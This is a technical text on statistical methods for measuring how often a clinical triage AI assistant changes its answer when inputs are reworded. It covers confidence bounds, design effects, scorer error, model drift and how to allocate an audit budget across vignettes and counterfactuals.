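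This procedure recomputes an ordinary interval after every run without correction. Stopping when the interval is narrow is less risky than stopping when it excludes an unwelcome value, because the width doesn't directly depend on whether the result is favourable. The harm is probably small for average scores over many problems. It is a greater risk for flips, because the audit ends too soon if too few occur by chance, as it does with a small pilot. With Wilson's interval and a target width of ten percentage points, the auditor stops after 35 draws if none of them flips. If the assistant's flip rate is 5%, this happens 17% of the time, and the auditor reports an estimate of zero. Ortin recommends that evaluators report and assess the stopping rule together with the interval's coverage.

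The UK AI Security Institute's tool optstop stops a test when a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. If the measured rate is below 1%, it first multiplies the interval's width by five, a safeguard that delays stopping (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). Across nine test settings of about 2,000 planned trials each, optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, with scores that differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. The savings were greatest for very high and very low scores, where the variance is small. None of the nine settings had a rate below 1%, so these results don't test the safeguard, which Pilditch examined separately. An audit of a stable triage assistant, with a flip rate near zero, would depend on that safeguard.

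## What the bounds assume

Suppose the triage assistant keeps its original answer on all 59 counterfactuals of the chest-pain vignette, and the auditor concludes with 95% confidence that its flip rate is below 5%. Besides a stopping rule fixed in advance, this conclusion depends on five assumptions. The counterfactuals must come from the distribution that the claim is about, and the auditor must draw them independently. Each outcome must lie in a known range. The scorer (the person or program that compares the answers) must recognise a real change. The model must stay the same from the first draw to the last. If any of these assumptions is false, a larger sample often only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

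### The distribution behind the claim

A hospital cares about the messages its own patients will send, but the auditor usually samples rewordings written by a language model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why applying the audit's results to patients' messages requires a separate assumption. Sampling from a test distribution bounds the failure rate only under that distribution. All the failures could occur on inputs that the test almost never produces but real users send most of the time. If the assistant flips whenever a message contains a misspelled drug name, and the paraphrasing model never misspells one, an audit of any size will miss those flips.

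An auditor who knows something about the real messages can extend her claim to them. If at least 90% of them follow her perturbation distribution and she knows nothing about the rest, a 5% limit in the audit becomes 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%, for real messages. If instead she knows that no kind of message is more than three times as common in reality as in the audit, the limit becomes three times 5%, or 15%. Both calculations require evidence about what patients write, which the audit doesn't provide.

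Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure based on word frequencies, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. But the real queries represent ordinary use, and Kaur acknowledges that the test prompts could still resemble real attacks.

### Draws that share a source

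Auditors often produce counterfactuals in groups. Suppose the auditor writes ten templates for a worried patient's message and makes ten variants of each by changing small details. If the assistant misreads one template, its output will probably flip on several of that template's variants. Flips can also be correlated when she asks a paraphrasing model for 50 rewordings in one conversation, because the model has its earlier versions in its context and may keep the same sentence structure or invented worry throughout.

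Kaur describes a more extreme case where an expert chooses each probe after seeing the response to the last one. Even a hundred such probes count as only one trial. To get a second trial, the tester has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt.

The cost of grouping follows from the variance of a sum, which equals the sum of all the variances and covariances. Let each outcome have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between two outcomes from the same source. This is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that items from one source have in common. The sum of V outcomes from one template contains V variances of σ² and V(V − 1) covariances of ρσ². Outcomes from different templates are independent and add no covariances. Adding up the templates and dividing by n², where n is the total number of outcomes, gives

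variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (V − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Independent draws would have a variance of σ²/n, so the grouped sample is as precise as

effective sample size = n / [1 + (V − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten variants per template and ρ = 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, and 100 variants are worth about 13 independent draws.

For flips, ρ equals the variance of the templates' flip rates divided by p(1 − p). ρ is zero if every template has the same flip rate, and one if each template either always flips or never flips.

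Adding variants of the same templates soon stops helping. As V grows, the effective sample size per template approaches 1/ρ, which is 1.35 at ρ = 0.74, so ten templates are equivalent to at most 13.5 independent draws. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) inverts the formula for a single source. An evaluator needs n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) correlated draws to match n₀ independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, matching five independent draws takes 9 correlated draws and matching nine takes 81, while no number can match ten.

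### A test of the formula on benchmark scores

The value of 0.74 comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which tested whether the design effect predicts the spread of real evaluation results. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates and fills each with different names and numbers. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered 20 variants of each of 250 templates, 64 times each. Qiu then repeatedly drew evaluations of 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from but keeping the mix of difficulty the same.

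| Templates × variants | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.74 | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 57 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 25 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 13 | 9.24 | 51% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row, because its formula uses the number of problems but not which templates they came from. With ten templates, it failed to contain the true score about half the time. Two equally good models could easily score ten points apart in such an evaluation.

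Qiu estimated ρ from 15 of the original questions and checked the prediction on the other 85. The simple formula predicted that ten templates would give a standard deviation √7.66 = 2.77 times as large as 100 templates, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The gap arose because the evaluations with 100 templates used a large share of the available templates without repeats, including 30 of the 40 for the hardest problems. When a sample includes a share t/T of all the sources, the variance between sources is multiplied by 1 − t/T, the finite-population correction. Drawing 30 of 40 therefore leaves a quarter of that variance. With this correction, the predicted ratio rose to 3.49.

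The same effect reduced the draws needed for a list of 500 names from 299 to 225, but it applies only if the claim is about that list. An auditor with ten templates who wants to make a claim about all the templates she could have written should widen her interval by a factor of 2.8, as Qiu recommends, not 3.5. When Qiu concentrated the problems on fewer templates, widening by the simple factor brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

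The grouping matters much less if the sources resemble each other. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and among 129 publicly submitted systems the median ρ between tasks from the same project was only 0.034. Taking 20 tasks from each of two projects, instead of 40 at random, still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, because the effect of even a small correlation grows with the number of tasks per project. Those 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Taking five tasks from each of eight projects gave a slightly smaller standard deviation than random selection, but only ten projects had enough tasks to be eligible, so each of these samples covered eight of the ten.

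Qiu's results have limits for an auditor of flips. They concern correct answers, and ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark, mostly ranging from 0.007 to 0.073 across the SWE-bench systems. The widened intervals also failed for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. They covered the true value as little as 76% of the time. An auditor who records whether any of several runs flips would be using this kind of score.

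Other evaluations show large correlations too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large on the reading test DROP, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Repeated runs of a single input are often highly correlated. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated attempts at the same coding task. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran each model 6,750 times across 225 vignettes and used the vignettes as the sample in its analysis. Treating every run as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

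### A claim about one patient

Every counterfactual of the chest-pain vignette shares the same woman, symptoms and pulse. This doesn't violate the independence assumption if the auditor's claim is only about this vignette, because the base input is then fixed, and rewordings drawn separately by the same rule are independent given that input. The 59 unchanged answers therefore support a flip rate below 5% for this vignette.

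The same 59 answers provide almost no evidence for a claim about patients in general, because they all come from one vignette, whose flip rate may be unusually low. In Qiu's terms, the auditor has one source and 59 variants. Whether outcomes count as dependent therefore depends on the claim, so she has to name the population of inputs before she can state her sample size.

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five responses each and reported four prompts with a harmful response. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But a user receives a single response, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. According to the report, about half of the responses were affected in one flagged case.

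Rewordings that share a template or a conversation remain dependent even when the patient is fixed. The auditor can avoid this by using each template once and starting a new conversation for every rewording, with the same instruction each time. If she has to group her draws, she can treat each template's average as a single outcome. These averages lie between 0 and 1 and are independent if she drew the templates independently, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, with n equal to the number of templates. Ten templates give a margin of 43 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for 100 independent draws. The 43-point margin is a worst case, but computing it requires no estimate of ρ.

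### Grouped draws without a flip

Grouping also makes the auditor more likely to see no flips. If flips are concentrated in a few templates, she may not draw any of those templates. Suppose she uses six templates with ten variants each, the overall flip rate is 5%, and the templates' flip rates follow a beta distribution. The table shows the chance that all 60 answers stay the same, and how many templates she would need to reduce that chance to 5%.

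| Intraclass correlation ρ | Chance of no flips in 6 × 10 draws | Templates needed, ten variants each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 11.8% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 41.0% | 21 |
| 1 | 73.5% | 59 |

Putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula gives the wrong probability of seeing no flips, because the design effect describes only the variance of an average, while that probability depends on the whole distribution of flip rates. At ρ = 0.1, the 60 draws have an effective sample size of 31.6, and the formula gives 0.95^31.6 = 19.8%, well above the 11.8% in the table. Kaur therefore advises evaluators to report the Clopper–Pearson interval for the raw counts alongside a second interval that models the grouping, and never to compute Clopper–Pearson from an effective sample size.

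An audit that finds flips can reveal grouping, because grouping makes flip rates differ between templates by more than chance would. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark with about 45 questions for each of 118 maintenance rules, the standard deviation of accuracy per rule averaged 0.222, compared with about 0.07 if the questions were independent. But an audit without flips provides no information about ρ. The auditor has to estimate it from earlier audits or a pilot, and Qiu found that a pilot needs at least 15 sources to be reliable.

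### Scores without an upper limit

An auditor who counts flips automatically satisfies the premise about range, but she may not if she measures something else. For example, the assistant might also state how many minutes the patient can safely wait, and the auditor might want to know how much this number changes on average when the wording changes.

An auditor who sees no change in 1,000 counterfactuals still cannot conclude that the average change is small. A second assistant could produce the same record while giving an absurd number on one wording in 100,000, which she would miss 99% of the time. If that wording changes the answer by a million minutes, the average change is ten minutes, and if it changes the answer by a billion, the average is 10,000 minutes. Her data cannot rule out either figure. A larger sample would not solve the problem, because a rarer wording could still have a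 large enough effect to produce the same averages.

Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved a general result of this kind in 1956. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states it, if scores have no limit in either direction, no method that is valid for every distribution with a finite average can give an interval of finite length for that average. If the auditor knows only that scores are never negative, the audit can show that the average is large but not that it is small. For example, by Markov's inequality, if the average change were below one minute, a sample average of 20 minutes or more would occur at most 5% of the time. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) builds its tests on this restriction to nonnegative scores.

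One remedy is clipping, where the auditor counts every change above 60 minutes as exactly 60 so that the scores have a known range. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that a known finite range is enough to avoid the impossibility result. For a margin of five minutes at δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality then requires 266 draws. However, the estimate describes the clipped change, so a change of a million minutes counts the same as a change of an hour. If the hospital is worried about very large changes, the auditor should also count how often they occur, which again means scoring each draw as 0 or 1.

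She can instead assume a limit on the variance. If the standard deviation is at most 20 minutes, Chebyshev's inequality gives the same five-minute margin with 320 draws. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) cites this argument as a way to get finite intervals for unbounded scores. The limit has to come from outside the sample, because the sample variance can be misleading, as in the waiting-time example, where it would be zero. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) states that mean estimation is impossible without some such limit known beforehand.

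A weaker assumption requires more draws. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (2015) considers scores whose variance may be infinite but whose average |X − μ|^1.5, for example, is known. No estimator can then guarantee a margin that shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), so halving the margin takes eight times as many draws, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

### How much instability comes from the scorer

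Counting flips requires deciding whether two answers differ. If the assistant replies "yes" to the original vignette and "she should be seen today" to a rewording, a program that looks for the word "yes" wrongly records a flip.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors of this kind explain much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported. The researchers tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers both by conventional methods, such as matching text or comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and by asking another language model whether the response matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the language model as judge, the standard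 deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Text matching can work well if it allows for different ways of writing the same answer. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the conventional scorer simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

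Better scoring removed most of the variation in benchmark scores, but these scores measure average accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer changed between right and wrong at least once. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%.

A language model used as a judge can be unstable too. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points more than repeating an identical prompt did when judges rated a summary's coherence, and by 5.7 points more when they judged whether a statement was true. An auditor should therefore keep the judge's instructions identical and prefer a yes-or-no question to a rating scale.

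### What scoring errors do to the estimate

Let s be the share of real flips that the scorer records, and f the share of unchanged answers that it wrongly records as flips. The recorded flip rate then approaches

recorded rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

as the sample grows. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same relation for judgments of correctness. Suppose the assistant's true flip rate is 1%, and the scorer catches 95% of real flips but has a false-flip rate of 3%. The recorded rate is 0.95% + 2.97%, or 3.9%. With 10,000 draws, the normal interval runs from about 3.5% to 4.3%, so the auditor would confidently rule out the true value.

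The error matters most when the true flip rate is low, because nearly all the answers are then unchanged and could be wrongly recorded as flips. A perfectly stable assistant would have a recorded flip rate of 3%. In the hospital's test, which allows four flips in 181 draws, it would fail 63% of the time.

If the auditor knows s and f, she can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (recorded rate − f) / (s − f).

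This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists introduced in 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. In the example, it gives (3.92 − 3)/(95 − 3), or 1%. But if she believes the false-flip rate is 2% instead of 3%, the corrected estimate is 2.1%, about twice the true value. By the normal approximation, she needs about 1,120 pairs of answers known to be equivalent to measure a false-flip rate of 3% to within one point, so checking the scorer can take more work than the audit itself.

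A poor scorer also makes the corrected estimate noisier. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance grows with 1/J², where J is s − f in this report's notation. At J = 0.5, the correction multiplies the variance by four. The paper also warns against using one calibration for two models when the judge's error rates differ between them, because the corrected comparison can favour the wrong model.

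Missed flips can make a model look more stable than it is. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that monitored customer transactions reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can't recover missed flips when none are recorded, because its estimate is then zero or less. The auditor can still set an upper limit on the true flip rate p if she knows the share s of flips that the scorer catches. The recorded rate is at least s × p, so she can divide its upper limit by s. If the scorer catches one flip in five, 59 draws without a recorded flip show only that the flip rate is below 25%. She needs 299 such draws to lower the limit to 5%.

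Asking the same judge several times does little to reduce these errors, because a judge that misjudges an answer once will usually do so again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found intraclass correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 for repeated ratings of the same item on the benchmark VerifyBench. By the design effect, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

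### A model that changes during the audit

The bounds assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, or at least that the probabilities of its answers are fixed. Among the judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, the ratings from two identical requests agreed between 63% and 100% of the time, depending on the judge.

This kind of randomness causes a problem that more counterfactuals can't solve, because every comparison uses the same base answer. Suppose the triage assistant says yes 95% of the time, whatever the wording. If the auditor runs the original vignette once and gets a yes, she will measure a flip rate of about 5%. But one time in twenty she will get a no, and measure about 95%. To avoid blaming the wording for this variation, she should run the base input many times to find its usual answer and count how often the answer changes without any rewording.

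A provider may also update a hosted model during the audit. If the flip rate is 1% for the first 100 draws and 9% for the next 100, the estimate will be close to 5%. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for this average, but the hospital will use only the newer model, whose flip rate is 9%. The auditor can record the model's version where the provider states it, and run the counterfactuals in random order so that an update doesn't affect one kind of input change more than another.

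She can also test for an update. At the end of the audit, she picks 59 earlier inputs at random and runs them again. If every answer is the same as before, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of answers to such inputs would now differ. If some answers have changed, she has to check whether repeated runs ordinarily vary that much before she attributes the changes to an update.

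## Many base inputs, several counterfactuals each

A hospital usually wants to know how often the triage assistant's answers flip across all its patients, not only for the woman with chest pain. The auditor therefore takes m vignettes as base inputs and draws k counterfactuals of each. Her sample now depends on two random draws, one of patients and one of rewordings. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, describe benchmark questions in the same way, with a question drawn at random and then its phrasing. In practice, they note, each question gets a single hand-written phrasing. With only that phrasing, an evaluator can't tell how much of the variation comes from the wording.

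Let pᵢ be the flip rate of vignette i. The auditor estimates the mean flip rate over patients by averaging all mk outcomes. For one vignette, the observed flip rate has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k. Because she also chose the vignette at random, the variance of pᵢ itself comes on top. Averaging over m independent vignettes divides the total by m:

variance of the mean flip rate = σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk).

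Here σ_b² is the variance of flip rates across vignettes, and σ_w² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance within a vignette. This is another form of the design effect, with intraclass correlation σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²).

Adding vignettes shrinks both terms, while adding counterfactuals of the same vignettes shrinks only the σ_w² term. For a fixed total of N = mk counterfactuals, the variance is (kσ_b² + σ_w²)/N, which grows with k. If that total is the only limit, the auditor should therefore use N vignettes with one counterfactual each.

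Suppose the assistant flips on half of the counterfactuals for one patient in five and never flips for the rest. The mean flip rate is 10%, σ_b² is 0.2 × 0.5² − 0.1² = 0.04, and σ_w² is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. With one counterfactual for each of 1,000 vignettes, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. With ten counterfactuals for each of 100 vignettes, the standard deviation is 2.12 points.

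Young and Matthews used one gender-swapped counterfactual for each of 9,346 patients, which is the most efficient design for estimating an average. With k = 1 and independently drawn patients, the outcomes are independent and all have the same probability of a flip, so the exact binomial calculations apply with n = m.

### When base inputs cost money

Vignettes are rarely free. A clinician may have to write or check each one, and the auditor needs at least one query to get its base answer. Let c_b be the cost of adding a vignette and c_w the cost of adding a counterfactual. A budget of C then pays for m = C/(c_b + kc_w) vignettes, and the variance becomes

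(σ_b² + σ_w²/k)(c_b + kc_w)/C.

When she multiplies out the brackets, only two of the four terms depend on k. One is kσ_b²c_w, which grows with k, and the other is σ_w²c_b/k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

k* = √(c_b σ_w² / (c_w σ_b²)).

Suppose a vignette costs $20 and a counterfactual costs $1, including a quick check that the rewording kept the clinical facts. With the variances above, k* = √(20 × 0.05/0.04) = 5. A budget of $5,000 buys 200 vignettes with five counterfactuals each.

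| Counterfactuals per vignette | Vignettes, 1,000 counterfactuals in total | Standard deviation (points) | Vignettes, $5,000 in total | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 238 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 500 | 1.14 | 227 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.58 | 200 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.12 | 166 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.92 | 125 | 1.84 |

The optimum is flat enough that using twice as many counterfactuals per vignette as the formula recommends raises the standard deviation by only 4%, so a rough guess at the costs and variances is good enough. If the base answer is the only extra cost of a vignette, c_b equals c_w and k* is 1.1, so one counterfactual per vignette is still best.

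*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* derives the same formula for repeated runs of coding problems and measures the variances for 16 models, with five runs of each of 99 problems. The ratio σ_w²/σ_b² was about 0.28, which gives k* = 0.53√(c_b/c_w). Five runs would be optimal only if a new problem cost 88 times as much as a run. Because the number of runs must be whole, two runs beat one only when a new problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run. The paper puts this threshold at about 3.5 times, where k* passes 1.

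Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, because about 80% of the problems either passed all five runs or failed all five. The most it could narrow in the triage example is 33%. Rewordings can produce a different ratio from repeated runs of one prompt, so the auditor needs her own pilot with at least two counterfactuals per vignette. She can't separate σ_w² from σ_b² with only one.

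The formula also assumes that more vignettes are available. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) studied how to divide a budget of model calls among questions, prompt wordings and repeats on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the recommended plan used all 200 available questions before adding wordings. A plan that only added questions stopped improving once it had used all 200.

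If the hospital's claim covers only those m vignettes, σ_b² drops out and the variance is σ_w²/(mk). For 200 vignettes with five counterfactuals each, the standard deviation is 0.71 points, compared with 1.58 for a claim about patients in general. Treating the 1,000 outcomes as independent gives 0.95, which is wrong for both claims. In the coding study, the interval from pooled runs was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems.

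One counterfactual per vignette is best for a plain average, but some measures need several outcomes from each input. Pairwise disagreement within a vignette, for example, is undefined for a single counterfactual. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyses a measure for which part of the noise falls with the square of the number of repeats. For that measure, repeating items can be worthwhile even when the total number of calls is fixed.

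### Finding the unstable inputs

A developer who wants to repair the assistant needs to know which patients get unstable answers, and she can learn little about this from a design that is efficient for estimating the average flip rate. With ten counterfactuals per vignette, the audit has only a 40% chance of detecting a flip in a vignette whose flip rate is 5%, so it misses most such vignettes.

For a single vignette, 59 counterfactuals reduce the chance of a miss to 5%. Across a test set these chances add up. If 50 of 500 vignettes have a flip rate of 5%, an audit with 59 counterfactuals each will miss two or three of them on average. To have a 95% chance of missing none, the auditor can apply the union bound and allow each vignette an error probability of 0.05/500, or 0.0001. She then needs

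n ≥ ln 0.0001 / ln 0.95 = 179.6,

or 180 counterfactuals per vignette and 90,000 in total. The union bound wastes almost nothing here. If all 500 vignettes had a flip rate of exactly 5% and their results were independent, an exact calculation would also give 180. If she knew that at most 50 had a rate that high, 135 would do.

She can use even fewer counterfactuals if she accepts a few errors. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate, the average share of wrong entries in a list of findings. Here the list contains the vignettes she certifies as having a flip rate below 5%. If all 500 had a flip rate of exactly 5%, about 500 × 0.95^k would show no flips in k counterfactuals by chance. Under Benjamini and Hochberg's rule, she certifies the j vignettes without a flip if this number is at most 5% of j.

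Suppose 400 of the 500 vignettes show no flips. The rule then requires 500 × 0.95^k ≤ 20, so 63 counterfactuals per vignette are enough, or 31,500 in total, about a third of what the union bound requires. If the results for different vignettes are independent, then on average over repeated audits, at most 5% of the certified vignettes will be unstable.

The auditor gives up the assurance about each patient. On average, up to 20 of the 400 certificates could be wrong, and she can't tell which. This may be acceptable when she is choosing where to spend a developer's time, but not when one missed patient could be seriously harmed. She also has to choose k before she knows how many vignettes will show no flips. With 63 counterfactuals each, the rule certifies nothing unless at least 395 vignettes show no flips, while with 90 each it needs only 99.

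The same method can instead list vignettes whose flip rate is above an acceptable 1%. With 59 counterfactuals each and a union bound over 500 vignettes, a vignette needs at least six flips to be listed. Under false-discovery control, four are enough once at least 30 vignettes have that many. A vignette with a flip rate of 10% is then listed 85% of the time instead of 55%. Here the method limits false positives, so the auditor still can't treat unlisted vignettes as stable.

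### Average-variant and any-variant failure

An auditor who tests ten rewordings of each vignette can report the share of all rewordings that flipped, or the share of vignettes with at least one flip. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari distinguish these quantities for filters that select documents, which fail when they exclude a reworded version of a relevant document. They call the set of variants of one item a cluster. The average-variant rate is the expected share of a cluster that fails, and the any-variant rate is the probability that at least one variant in the cluster fails.

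For the triage assistant, the average-variant rate is the mean flip rate, regardless of cluster size. The any-variant rate with k independent counterfactuals is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k, which rises with k. Two assistants can both have a mean flip rate of 10% if one flips half the time for a fifth of patients and never for the rest, while the other flips 10% of the time for every patient.

| Rewordings per vignette | Any-variant rate, flips concentrated | Any-variant rate, flips spread evenly |
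|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 19% | 41% |
| 10 | 20% | 65% |
| 50 | 20% | 99% |

An any-variant rate therefore can't be interpreted without the number of variants tested per input. It suits a hospital where the assistant receives many differently worded messages about the same problem and one wrong answer can do serious harm. The average-variant rate describes what happens when each patient writes once.

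The any-variant rate also requires different sampling. The auditor must run every counterfactual in each cluster and record one yes or no for the whole cluster. If the vignettes and their clusters are independent, these records are too, so the exact binomial limit applies with n equal to the number of vignettes.

To bound the average-variant rate, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari pick one variant at random from each cluster. Each pick fails with probability equal to the average-variant rate, so the number of failures is again exactly binomial. With 300 clusters, no failures and an error probability of 2.5%, the upper limit is 1.22%. If the auditor instead averages the failure share within each cluster and applies Hoeffding's inequality, the margin alone is 7.84 percentage points. If she has run every variant and no cluster contains a failure, she doesn't need the random pick, because the average-variant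 rate can't exceed the any-variant rate.

Their paper also describes a way to make several claims without dividing the error probability. The auditor fixes an order, tests each claim at the full 5% and stops at the first one that fails. Suppose she wants to know how many rewordings the assistant can be given before the any-variant rate exceeds 15%. She fixes clusters of one, two, five and ten rewordings, each containing the smaller ones, and tests them in that order. The rate cannot fall as the clusters grow, so she makes a false claim only if the first cluster size whose true rate exceeds 15% passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. If she wanted a numerical limit on the rate for every size, she would have to divide the 5% among them.

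### Sharing information between inputs

So far the auditor has learned about each vignette only from its own counterfactuals. If she uses the same rewording templates for every vignette, results on one can help predict results on another. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in PromptEval, a method for estimating how a model's accuracy varies over many prompt templates.

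PromptEval treats the evaluation as a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question, and runs only a small share of the cells. In its simplest form, it assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))),

where θᵢ describes how well template i works and βⱼ how hard question j is. It fits these values to the observed cells, predicts the others and computes a score for every template. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text. The sampling rule spreads the runs evenly, so that no template or question has far fewer than the rest.

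Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on MMLU with 15 models and 100 templates. They report accurate estimates of the distribution of scores over templates using only as many runs as two full templates would take, a fiftieth of the grid. In a comparison within single subjects, 200 runs, or 0.81% of the grid on average, were enough for the median template, but the best and worst templates needed more.

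The proof that PromptEval's estimates converge to the true values requires the logistic model to be correct. In its simplest form, the model assumes that a template which helps on one question helps on all. A robustness audit may need to find the exceptions, such as an anxious tone that changes the answer only for patients with chest pain, and PromptEval would miss such an exception in the cells it didn't run. PromptEval is therefore better suited to comparing templates than to certifying that the answer is stable for an individual patient.

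### Spending more queries where they help most

An auditor who wants to find every vignette that can flip can stop testing each one once it flips. In the example with 500 vignettes, the 100 unstable ones take two counterfactuals on average to flip, while the 400 stable ones still need 180 each. Stopping at the first flip therefore reduces the total from 90,000 counterfactuals to about 72,000.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, choose each query based on the results so far. They start with a beta prior for each prompt's pass rate, the probability that the model behaves as desired, and update it after every run. They want to count the prompts whose pass rate exceeds a threshold, so they next run the prompt they expect to reduce uncertainty about this count the most.

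On two benchmarks for AI agents, the method needed 43–44% fewer runs on average than dividing the runs equally, and on the chat benchmark MT-Bench it needed less than half as many. With a threshold of 95%, it saved nothing on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, because the model refused most of them nearly every time and confirming a rate above 95% takes many runs even without a failure. With thresholds of 80% or less, it saved 54–84% of the runs on that benchmark. A flip-rate limit of 5% corresponds to a pass rate of 95%, so an audit of a mostly stable triage assistant resembles the case where the method saved nothing.

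Choosing prompts based on earlier results doesn't invalidate the Bayesian calculation, but its result still depends on the prior and on treating the prompts as independent. Kher and colleagues also studied repeated runs of fixed prompts. An auditor could replace each run with a new counterfactual drawn by the same rule.

To estimate a mean flip rate over a fixed set of vignettes most precisely with a given total number of counterfactuals, an auditor should make the number for vignette i proportional to its standard deviation, √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), a rule known since Jerzy Neyman's work on surveys in the 1930s. If she knew in advance which fifth of the vignettes flips half the time, she would use all the counterfactuals on those and reduce the variance by 80%, but in practice she has to use some of them to find out which vignettes those are.

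*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each task the same number of pilot runs, then divides the remaining runs by Neyman's rule. If every pilot run of a task gives the same result, its observed variance is zero, which was also a problem when using small pilots to plan a sample size. The paper avoids this with a Bayesian model that estimates each task's variance partly from the other tasks. To save time, the software also starts some later runs before the pilot has finished, based on which ones it is predicted to need.

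They tested the method on 107 combinations of model and benchmark, using pass rates estimated from 1,024 answers per task. The variance was 12.8% lower than with equal division at an average of eight runs per task, and 33.6% lower at 64. Perfect knowledge of the pass rates would have reduced it by about 60%. In one combination, the method did up to 2.4% worse than equal division. Because the method has to wait for the pilot, it reached a given precision faster than equal division only with 16 or more runs per task.

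These reductions apply only to the σ_w² term. For a claim about patients in general, differences between vignettes account for 80% of the variance in the $5,000 audit, so cutting the other 20% by a third would reduce the total by only 7%.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide the budget between new tasks and repeats of selected tasks, and use disagreement between repeats to bound the error. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method gave narrower confidence intervals on average than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%. The method helps most when repeated runs of a task agree, so it would suit a stable assistant better than an erratic one.

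## Separating one factor's effect from general sensitivity

Suppose the auditor swaps the patient's gender in thousands of vignettes and finds that 15% of the assistant's answers flip, give or take half a percentage point. That estimate is precise, but it doesn't show whether gender caused the flips. Replacing "she" with "he" also changes the wording, and an assistant that reacts to any change of wording would flip its answers too.

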